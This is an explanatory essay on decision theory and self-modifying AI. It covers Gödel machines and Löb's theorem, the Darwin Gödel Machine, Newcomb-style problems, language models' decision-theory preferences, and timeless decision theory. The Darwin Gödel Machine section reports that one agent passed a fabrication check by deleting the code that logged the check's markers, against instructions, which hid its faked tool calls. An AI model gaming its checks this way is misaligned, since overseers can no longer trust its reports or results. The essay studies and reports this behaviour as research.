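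Even if the patch worked, the machine could no longer judge all its parts by one standard, and some parts, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest of the machine, would have to stay fixed. But Schmidhuber had presented the absence of unmodifiable software as essential to his optimality result.

Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to be able to do things this patch would not allow, such as weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, a stricter kind that does not assume every statement is either true or false. Under the patch, a verifier can come to accept fewer theorems but never more. The machine could therefore move from classical to intuitionistic logic but never back, regardless of their merits.

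Dai answered that the machine needed no separate compartment for the verifier. The programmers could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove that it accepted the same proofs faster. He granted that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not correct a mistake in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would restrict new verifiers in this way. He knew of no formal system for expected utility in which a machine could prove that a shortcut would probably help, rather than that it always gives the same answer.

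Dai's plan also conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if his axioms let the machine prove two things. The first is that a faster verifier is an improvement. The second is that a faster verifier would not be an improvement if the axioms were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system can prove any rewrite useful and a faster verifier would accept harmful rewrites sooner. Together, these results prove that the axioms are consistent, which no consistent system of this kind can prove about itself. A consistent machine must therefore lack one of the two proofs. Dai's plan could still work for a machine that cannot derive the consequences of an inconsistency, or one that runs too briefly for an inconsistency to do harm.

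### Acting without proof

Michael Roy Ames (2004), another participant in the thread, questioned the demand for proof. Ames argued that only a machine that insists on complete proof gets stuck. People change their minds on reasonable evidence and check their ideas against the world, and a designer could let an AI do the same, accepting as little doubt as the designer liked.

Ames was right that the difficulty comes from insisting on proof. But small doubts add up over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To keep its doubt below some limit, the machine would also have to measure it, which means assigning probabilities to mathematical claims it has not settled. Schmidhuber did allow for error-prone hardware, on which every theorem would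 hold only with some probability, but that doesn't cover doubt about whether the axioms are sound.

Goertzel also thought reliance on proof was a limitation. He suggested that chance, or contact with the outside world, could push an inconsistent AI into states that no one could predict from its axioms, though he admitted this was risky. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be able to contain a contradiction without proving every statement. But he saw no use in the contradiction itself unless someone could show that inconsistent systems tend to prove true and useful statements in particular.

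### From the cartoon to the 2011 thread

The opening panels of Yudkowsky's 2008 *Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* are relevant to Ames's point. Yudkowsky writes that people trust Peano arithmetic (PA) because everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true, and he calls the step from this record to "PA is always right" scientific induction. This evidence comes from outside the system, and a Gödel machine has no rule for turning a good track record into the general statement it needs.

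The problem took up much of Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. That November, a LessWrong member who had tried and failed to solve it posted a summary, *AI reflection problem*. The first version of the post proposed replacing "there is a proof of P" with "*t* is a proof of P", for a particular *t*. A machine can check any single proof and then accept its conclusion. But to approve a verifier in advance, the machine has to reason about every proof the verifier might accept, and commenters pointed out that this again requires the general statement that Löb's theorem rules out.

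One commenter quoted Dai's 2004 solution as apparently correct, and another explained why it fell short. A machine that judges rewrites by assuming that it is consistent could approve a copy of its theorem prover, but not a copy of the rule it uses to judge them. To approve that rule, it would have to prove that actions that look good on the assumption of consistency are also good without that assumption.

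Another commenter asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. A rewrite has to be better than every alternative the machine might find by waiting, so the first one it makes will probably be close to the best possible. The proof is easy in the lever world, but the search for one might go on forever where no program can compute the best strategy, or where the axioms are too weak to prove that a strategy is best. Löb's theorem would then be only one of several obstacles. Nobody in the thread could settle the question, which matters as much to Schmidhuber's design as Yudkowsky's objection does.

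The same commenter proposed a simpler machine. A fixed outer program would search for proofs and replace an inner program, which would do all the acting. The outer program could install an inner program that changed itself. This design loses little speed, but the original problem reappears when the outer program installs a new inner program. If the new program also rewrites itself based on proofs in the same system, the outer program can install it only if it can rely on those proofs being correct. Someone else asked what would happen if the inner program altered the outer one.

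Another comment complained that Yudkowsky considered the problem critical to Friendly AI, yet to learn about it "we have to read 7 year old sl4 posts". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the problem formally in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares showed in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent much like a Gödel machine could justify minor changes to itself, under certain assumptions about the outside world.

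### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

More than twenty years after Schmidhuber's paper, Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a self-rewriting program that tries each change and measures the result, instead of first proving that the change is beneficial (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). They considered such a proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. An extra tool, for instance, may help one language model and hinder another.

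The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

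Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems from real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They then ran the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark each agent had not trained on.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
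| SWE-bench agent, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Most of the gains carried over, though the agent evolved on Polyglot improved by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. When the researchers kept the agent that made the modifications fixed, progress soon slowed, which suggests that self-modification contributed to the gains. Results were also worse without the archive. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it to a new high. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

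The system relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher score is better at programming, and so at improving itself. This assumption has the same role that "if the verifier accepts P, then P" had in 2004, and a similar assumption failed in one experiment. The language model sometimes made up tool calls and their results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and detected fake calls by checking for markers that the code attached to real ones. One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The fabrication continued undetected. Such cheating was more common when the agents could read the detection code.

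Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could make the resulting faults worse with each generation. The code might also become too complicated for people to follow. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and reported no sign of malicious behaviour.

They also prevented the agents from modifying the program that chooses parents and maintains the archive, mainly to save computation. This resembles the fixed outer program proposed in 2011. They suggest that future systems include an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered fixed parts a defect because he wanted a machine that could improve everything about itself. But a part the agent can't edit is a sensible precaution when the agent has already disabled one of its own tests.

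According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, an empirical proxy for Schmidhuber's requirement that a rewrite be good for all the rewrites that follow it. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places in the same line of work, lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which restores much of the freedom Schmidhuber wanted but without the proofs that were supposed to make it safe.

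## "Rational agents should win": the 2008 criterion and its critics

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, posted on 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky argued that winnings should determine what is rational, a claim he had only assumed in his reply to Finney. He wrote that he had worked out a decision theory but that explaining it would take a small book, so the post gave only his motives for wanting one. The first was that rational agents should win, where winning means getting whatever they value, which can include other people's happiness.

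Finney said the one-boxers were wealthy because the predictor rewards irrationality, which was the standard explanation among causal decision theorists. Yudkowsky argued against it roughly as follows.

1. A predictor could reward a gene, or a habit of thought such as always picking the alphabetically last option. People who lacked the gene or the habit would then have a fair complaint.
2. The predictor in Newcomb's problem does neither. It pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever reasoning leads them to do so.
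3. A two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 therefore lacked nothing that the one-boxer had except the choice, and she was free to make that choice.
4. A rational agent never envies someone else's mere choice.
5. So a theory whose followers predictably end up envying other people's choices is wrong.

Yudkowsky counted step 4 as part of what he meant by "rational". He applied the same standard to his own methods, saying he would give up Bayesian reasoning if it systematically earned less than some alternative merely because of the decisions it led to. He wanted to find out which agents leave with the most money before deciding what to call reasonable, which reversed the usual order. He conceded that none of this was a knockdown criticism of CDT.

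### Rachel and Irene

The post quotes a causal theorist's best answer, which comes from James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it. Irene refuses the bill and is rich. Rachel, who follows causal decision theory, takes it, and Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich too.

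Rachel answers that she never had a chance at the million. She is the type who takes the money and the psychologist knew it, so her options on Monday were $1,000 and nothing, while Irene's were $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. Rachel took the better of her two options and Irene took the worse of hers. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but that this is a wish to have Irene's options and doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

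Rachel's position is consistent, and if her account was empty, she would have gained nothing by refusing. Yudkowsky replied that the "type" she envies is only a disposition to choose differently, so she envies the choice itself. The two sides disagree about what Rachel may treat as settled while she deliberates. She regards her type as a fact about her, like her height, and reasons from it. Yudkowsky thought that her decision settles which type she is, so she can't use her type as a premise. He didn't argue for this at any length in the 2008 post. To defend it, he needed an account of what a decision settles besides the movement of one's own hand, which he offered only with timeless decision theory.

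### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Joyce and Yudkowsky agreed that you should become the refusing type if there is still time, and a CDT agent that can edit its own code would do so. If it doesn't know exactly which problems of this kind it will face, it will want to become an agent that does well on them in general.

But the agent it becomes is not quite the one Yudkowsky wanted. A CDT agent judges a rewrite by its effects, and a rewrite can't affect what has already happened. Suppose an AI starts up on Monday, rewrites itself at noon on Tuesday, and will face two reliable predictors on Friday. The early predictor copied the AI's code on Monday evening and prepared a box at once. The late one will do the same on Wednesday. Let *q* be the AI's probability that the early predictor filled the box. On Tuesday the AI's options look like this.

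| | Late predictor's boxes | Early predictor's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| New code takes one box | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| New code takes both | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The AI therefore writes code that takes one box from the late predictor and both from the early one. But the early predictor could foresee from Monday's code that the rewritten AI would take both boxes, so it left the million-dollar box empty. The AI collects $1,001,000 in total, while an agent that took one box each time would have collected $2,000,000.

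The same thing happens with copies. If the AI copies itself after the rewrite, the copies will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a single edit determined what both of them do. If someone had copied it before the rewrite, the two AIs would make matching edits and still defect against each other afterward, because neither edit causes the other.

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham describes the extreme case, in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent can't bind itself early enough to affect that forecast, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The equivalent for an AI is a predictor that studied its design before anyone switched it on.

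The rewritten agent therefore treats otherwise identical problems differently depending on whether the prediction was made before or after the rewrite. An engineer who wants an AI that always takes one box can't get it by building a CDT agent and letting it rewrite itself. A causal theorist would add that the engineer has no reason to want such an AI, because a rewrite can't change what a predictor has already put in the box.

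### Good dispositions and rational acts

In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using his slogan because some readers had taken it to mean that anyone who declared themselves a rationalist should succeed at everything without effort. He had meant it as a warning against consoling oneself after repeated losses by thinking how reasonable one had been. He considered saying instead that rationality is "systematized winning". On this view, people should reconsider what they call rational if an agent they call irrational beats them systematically and predictably, but not if someone merely gets lucky in a lottery.

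The philosopher Richard Chappell thought the slogan blurred the distinction between dispositions that have high expected value all things considered and those that have it because of the acts they lead to. The two can differ when other people reward or punish you for the disposition itself. He drew the distinction in a blog post, *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), and took it to LessWrong the following August. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (Chappell 2010) noted that the philosopher David Gauthier had held a view like Yudkowsky's, and used a variation on one of Derek Parfit's counterexamples to that view.

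Chappell discusses a case in which Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats whatever the cost to himself. Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore threats. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and both die. Chappell thought that Joe did well to acquire the disposition but that ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish.

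Both halves of this verdict are tempting, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that Joe loses 1 unit by shining shoes and 10,000 by dying, that Tom threatens a compliant Joe every day, and that Tom's glitch has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day. Joe loses 1 unit a day if he complies, but only an expected 0.01 a day if he takes the pill. On the day of the glitch, though, he loses 10,000 units by acting on the disposition, when he would have lost 1 by shining the shoes.

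Chappell read the Rachel story the same way. Rachel would most like to have Irene's disposition, so that the psychologist pays her, and then to surprise everyone by taking the thousand as well. She doesn't envy Irene's choice. One commenter answered that a perfect predictor forecasts the choice itself. If a bolt of lightning were going to change your mind at the last moment, the predictor would have allowed for it, so Rachel's favourite outcome can't occur. It can occur if the predictor is right only 95 per cent of the time, though nobody can plan on it.

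Chappell had also imagined a demon who tortures people for being too rational. Another commenter objected that this demon punishes a way of thinking, while the theories discussed on LessWrong were for situations in which the world responds only to what you would do. That objection answers the demon case, which Yudkowsky's first step had already excluded, but not Joe's case, because Tom responds to what Joe would do. A third commenter, who preferred orthodox game theory, complained that every example needed an impossibly good predictor. Someone replied that two AIs might obtain each other's source code and simulate each other, so a decision theory for AIs has to work for agents whose choices are predicted.

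Chappell accepted that a person building a creature should want it to use whichever decision procedure gives the best results, but he was asking which acts are rational. Many of his opponents did want to build a creature, which partly explains why they and Chappell talked past one another. However, they also thought that one-boxing was the rational act.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Philosophers had meanwhile found another way to defend a theory whose followers end up poor, by blaming the followers' inability to bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made this argument in 2004 using a case they called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she is expelled from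 Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would accept only some large finite number of pieces and keep nearly all of the apple. Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in her decision theory.

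Meacham rejected the excuse. An Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacked, so she faces a different problem, and a theory's good results in that problem don't make up for its bad results in the original. The excuse doesn't even defend CDT in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may act before the agent is born, leaving her no chance to bind herself first.

Meacham also did not think that the one-boxers' wealth established EDT. He cites another case of Arntzenius's, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and you bet on each game. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning any game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. The causal agent ignores the prediction because it has no bearing on who will win the game. It bets on the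 Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. The evidential agent reasons that if it is going to win, it would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees, and if it is going to lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to finish $7 behind.

Meacham suggested that an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset. The agent compares complete strategies using the probabilities it started with, then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. His draft is dated 20 May 2009, about three months before Wei Dai posted a similar rule on LessWrong.

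Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) is the fullest defence of judging decision theories by their success. Greene treats Newcomb's problem as an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more than taking one. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents with one-boxing theories earn about $1,000,000 and agents with two-boxing theories earn about $1,000. Both results are correct, but Greene prefers the second test because, once differences in ability, information and luck are removed, it would be odd if being rational made an agent do worse.

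He agrees with Yudkowsky that the predictor does not reward irrationality, since it pays the people it predicts will one-box. He excludes cases in which someone kills everyone who uses a particular theory. Counting those cases against the theory would be like rejecting a flu drug because a poisoner had attacked exactly the patients who received it.

Greene found none of the existing proposals satisfactory. On a causal reading, Meacham's rule depends on the agent's initial probability that the prediction has not yet been made. Planning to take one box gains $1,000,000 if the prediction is still to come and gives up $1,000 either way, so the plan has a positive expected gain only if that probability exceeds 0.001. Greene saw no clear way to set the probability. He also excluded cases in which the predictor acts before the agent exists, because he thought they test whatever produced the agent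 rather than the agent's decision-making. This leaves out one of the cases in which a self-modified CDT agent does worse than Yudkowsky wanted, so Greene's defence only partly supports the 2008 criterion.

### Blackmail, a bomb and the meaning of "winning"

Later critics mainly targeted functional decision theory (FDT), a descendant of the timeless and updateless theories. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at length in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares presented it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, counting that output's effects wherever the function runs, including inside a predictor.

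Schwarz had refereed the longer paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal that rejected it. The main example in his *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) is blackmail. Someone who is extremely good at predicting who will pay threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone. Schwarz called this recommendation insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

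Whether refusing is the better policy depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose he demands $1, ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, and he approaches only those he expects to pay but misjudges a fraction *e* of people. A payer then loses 1 − *e* dollars on average, and a refuser loses *e* × 1,000,000 dollars. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million.

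Schwarz used the case to ask what it means to say that FDT agents do better. Among people who face the demand, payers do far better than refusers. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer chose not to threaten. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. Whatever you see, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, but people who would take one box mostly see a million dollars. Schwarz granted that an engineer designing an agent should look at results over its whole life, but argued that the best design still depends on the environment and on what the agent cares about. The engineer could build a causal agent too proud to pay blackmailers, which would refuse because refusing served its own values. It would still take both boxes from a predictor, but Schwarz thought that such predictors practically never turn up in a world like ours,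 which is a safer assumption about people than about programs.

A reader objected in January 2019 that the situations in which FDT agents lose are impossible if the forecasts are perfect and rare if the forecasts are nearly perfect. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors and that average success across a population seemed to him the wrong test. He preferred to compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how agents came to be in them, but admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

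The philosopher William MacAskill made the conflict starker with a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you, predicted that you would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. She left a note saying this. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function gave "Left", the simulation would have too, and there would be no bomb. He thought any acceptable theory must recommend the act with the better outcome when you know for certain what each act will bring.

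Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft, held that expected utility should be calculated from the probabilities that describe how people come to be in the situation. Someone with a policy of taking Left burns with a probability of 10^−24, and someone with a policy of taking Right almost always pays $100. By that measure, Left is the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than about $10^26. Another commenter pointed out that the answer also depends on what the simulated you saw. If the simulated you saw an empty Left box, you can plan to take Left when the box is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. Under that plan, a bomb means that the predictor has made her one mistake, and the updateless theory also recommends paying the $100.

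MacAskill also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares used several measures of success without choosing between them. Sometimes they meant an agent's average result over many repetitions of one dilemma, sometimes how well a theory's users tend to do in practice, and sometimes results in worlds other than the agent's own. He proposed judging acts and characters separately, each by its consequences. You could then say that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

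FDT's defenders usually restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. This excludes worlds that punish agents for using a particular theory. Critics were still raising such worlds in June 2026, when a reply to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* pointed out that one can be invented for any theory. The restriction is less help against Schwarz, who observed that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. Calling the problem fair assumes that the contents depend on the choice in the sense that matters, which is what the two sides dispute. The criterion therefore can't refute CDT without assuming the point in dispute. It is more useful to a designer, who can say which situations the agent is likely to meet and compare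 the results. None of these critics denies that a disposition can be worth installing even if it sometimes produces an act they would call irrational. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides may be pursuing different projects.

### How language models answer

Most recent language models take one box in Newcomb's problem. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models which favoured one-boxing also tended to reason better about decision theory. Their benchmark, DTBench, contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, according to the research group Epoch AI. Every model in an informal 2025 test, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, took one box, as did all seven in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026). Two of the seven switched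 when the tester cut the million to $1,001. This need not be inconsistent, because with a 99 per cent accurate predictor the expected payoffs under EDT are then about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. The models' preference for one-boxing may come from LessWrong, and training can change such preferences. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play against copies of itself. Each player scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. The researchers reinforced each answer according to how far its score exceeded its group's average. A defector can never score below that average, so the model learned to defect, although a group of defectors earns less than a group of cooperators. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct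 theory, and 24 of its answers to DTBench's attitude questions moved from EDT to CDT, while 2 moved the other way. The researchers also questioned Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, and each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

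## Timeless decision theory, 2009–2010

In July 2009 Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers that he had a theory, which he called timeless decision theory (TDT), that gave good answers to Newcomb's problem and similar problems without precommitment. He said that writing it up would take a long series of posts and that he had more urgent things to write, unless someone let him turn it into a PhD thesis. In the meantime he asked readers to help with problems the theory couldn't solve. Dai, who saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, posted his own theory in August in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

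Within days Yudkowsky gave in and listed his main ideas in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The theory restates the Golden Law of 2003, which is to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, wherever it is carried out. It adds a method for working out which other facts depend on that output, using the causal graphs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had made into a general theory of cause and effect.

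### Causal graphs and surgery

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to the things it directly affects. In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky explains the idea with a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each item, or node, gets its value from its direct causes plus some chance element of its own, and the chance elements must be independent of one another. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product:

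P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that it is summer, an 80 per cent chance that a summer day is dry, and a 30 per cent chance that the sprinkler is on in summer. Suppose that a running sprinkler on a dry day makes the sidewalk damp 99 per cent of the time, and that a damp sidewalk is slippery 80 per cent of the time. The chance of all five together is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8 per cent.

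The graph separates seeing from doing. Seeing a wet sidewalk should make you think it more likely that it has rained, but pouring a bucket of water on the sidewalk shouldn't. Pearl represents the bucket by "surgery" on the graph. You delete the arrows that lead into the wetness node, set the node to "wet", and follow the effects along the arrows that lead out of it. The factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) drops out of the product, the season and the rain keep their old probabilities, and only the slipperiness changes. In these terms, EDT treats your own act as an observation, while CDT treats it as surgery.

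Causal graphs also include a rule about correlation. If neither of two events affects the other, you know the state of all their common causes, and you have seen none of their common effects, then you should learn nothing about one event from the other. For example, suppose someone sends copies of a letter to Mars and Venus. If you haven't read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one. If you read the letter before it was sent, you learn nothing new about the Venus copy by opening the Mars envelope.

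### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's central example breaks this rule. A factory on Earth builds two calculators, sets both to compute 123 × 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspect both completely before they leave, but you don't do the multiplication yourself. If you then hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, even if no signal could yet have passed between them.

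You had already observed every physical cause that the calculators share, so by the rule the two displays should have been independent. They weren't, so the graph must be missing a common cause. Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the abstract computation 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. Your uncertainty about this result is called logical uncertainty, because the result follows from things you already know, but you haven't worked it out.

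In inference, the new node behaves like any other cause. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator is faulty. Yudkowsky claimed only that our ignorance about computations has the same structure as our ignorance about causes, not that numbers physically act on machines.

His manuscript uses bets to argue for the extra node. Two calculators far apart are about to show the result of 678 × 987, and someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the first calculator shows 669,186, or for one that pays $10 if the second shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the first shows 669,186 and the second shows 669,168. In a graph without the extra node, the two displays are independent, so this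 combination has a probability of one quarter and the ticket is worth $25.

### The rule for choosing

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and while the agent is still thinking, it doesn't know the result. Yudkowsky therefore put a node for that result in the graph and performed the surgery there. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* the agent chooses the action A that gives the highest value of

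Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A []-> O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes O. The symbols have the following meanings.

- *Utility(O)* is how much the agent values outcome O.
- *This computation* is the calculation that the formula itself describes. The formula therefore has to refer to itself, which it can do with the diagonal device used in the proof of Löb's theorem.
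- *[]->* means "if this were so, then that would be so". You evaluate it by surgery, setting the computation's output to A and following the arrows. (The box has nothing to do with provability.)
- *Rest of universe* stands for what the agent holds fixed, which includes the starting state of its own computation, such as its desires.

Drescher had given an example of why a decision rule can't draw every valid inference from a supposed action. Suppose action number *i* is worth *i* points. An agent has worked out that action 7 is worth 7 and now considers action 6. It knows it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picks action 6, action 6 must be worth at least 7, which contradicts its being worth 6. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky (2009) explained that surgery blocks this inference. Once you cut the output off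 from the reasons that produced it, you can't infer anything about those reasons by supposing a different output. The cut may also be needed to prevent an infinite regress, since otherwise the formula would have to predict its own output before computing it.

### Three problems worked through the graph

**Newcomb's problem.** To make the prediction mechanical, the manuscript describes Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at seven o'clock, runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy makes his own choice at eight. The graph has a node for the result of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's. A third arrow goes from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. If Andy sets the result to "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills the box, and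 Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" would get him only $1,000, so he takes one box.

A causal agent cuts the graph lower down, at the act itself, so in its model the choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. Suppose the predictor filled that box in 63 of its last 100 games, and the agent uses this rate. It values taking only the opaque box at $630,000 and taking both at $631,000, so it takes both and finds $1,000. Yudkowsky added a side bet that costs $100 and returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The agent expects to gain $215 and loses its $100. It can avoid this loss by working out in advance that it will take both boxes and that the opaque box is therefore empty. But then it must also believe that it would get nothing by taking only the opaque box, though if it tried this out of curiosity, it would find $1 million.

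The predictor doesn't need to run an exact copy of Andy's thinking. It could skip the parts that make no difference, such as his noticing the colour of the walls, just as the young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. For an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and gave it a probability of error. With 95 per cent accuracy, the two choices are worth $950,000 and $51,000, the same as under EDT. He called this treatment "somewhat ad-hoc" because such graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about how one piece of mathematics bears on another.

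In the smoking lesion problem, the gene has one arrow to cancer and another to the liking for cigarettes, which is part of the starting state of the agent's computation. No arrow runs from the computation's result to the gene. The agent first takes account of its own desires, along with whatever evidence they provide about its genes, and then performs the surgery. Its choice then makes no difference to its probability of cancer, so it smokes, as a causal agent does. The procedure therefore includes the tickle defence, and the agent still gets the million in Newcomb's problem. This works only if the agent can observe its own desires. Yudkowsky said that the theory as he had formulated it didn't cover agents that couldn't.

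The chewing-gum version in the manuscript has another difficulty. If everyone who heard about the research reasoned well, they would all chew gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. To keep the correlation, Yudkowsky supposed that people without the gene reason evidentially and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers reason in some other way. Carriers then share a decision computation. A carrier who uses TDT chews gum, because if the result of that computation were "avoid gum", all carriers would avoid it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be evidence of lacking the gene, and the death rate among carriers would rise from 89 to 99 per cent.

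In Parfit's Hitchhiker, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. She cares only about money and is very good at reading faces. She will take you to town if she expects you to pay her $100 once you get there. You care only about yourself, nobody will enforce the agreement, and you will never meet her again.

Once in town, a causal agent doesn't pay, because paying costs $100 and gains nothing. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is safe and paying would be no further good news. The driver can tell this from their faces and leaves both to die. In the timeless graph, the result of your decision has one arrow to what you do in town and another to the driver's forecast, which determines whether you get there. If you set the result to "don't pay", the forecast changes and you die in the desert. You therefore pay, even though you are already in town.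 You would pay even if you hadn't known that the driver was making a forecast, so you don't need to have promised or resolved to pay beforehand.

The driver's predictions don't have to be especially accurate. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to you and she is right with probability *r*, the expected value of being a payer is *r* × $999,900, and that of being a refuser is (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. Paying is better once *r* is slightly above one half.

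| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstains, unless the tickle defence works | smokes | smokes |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays |

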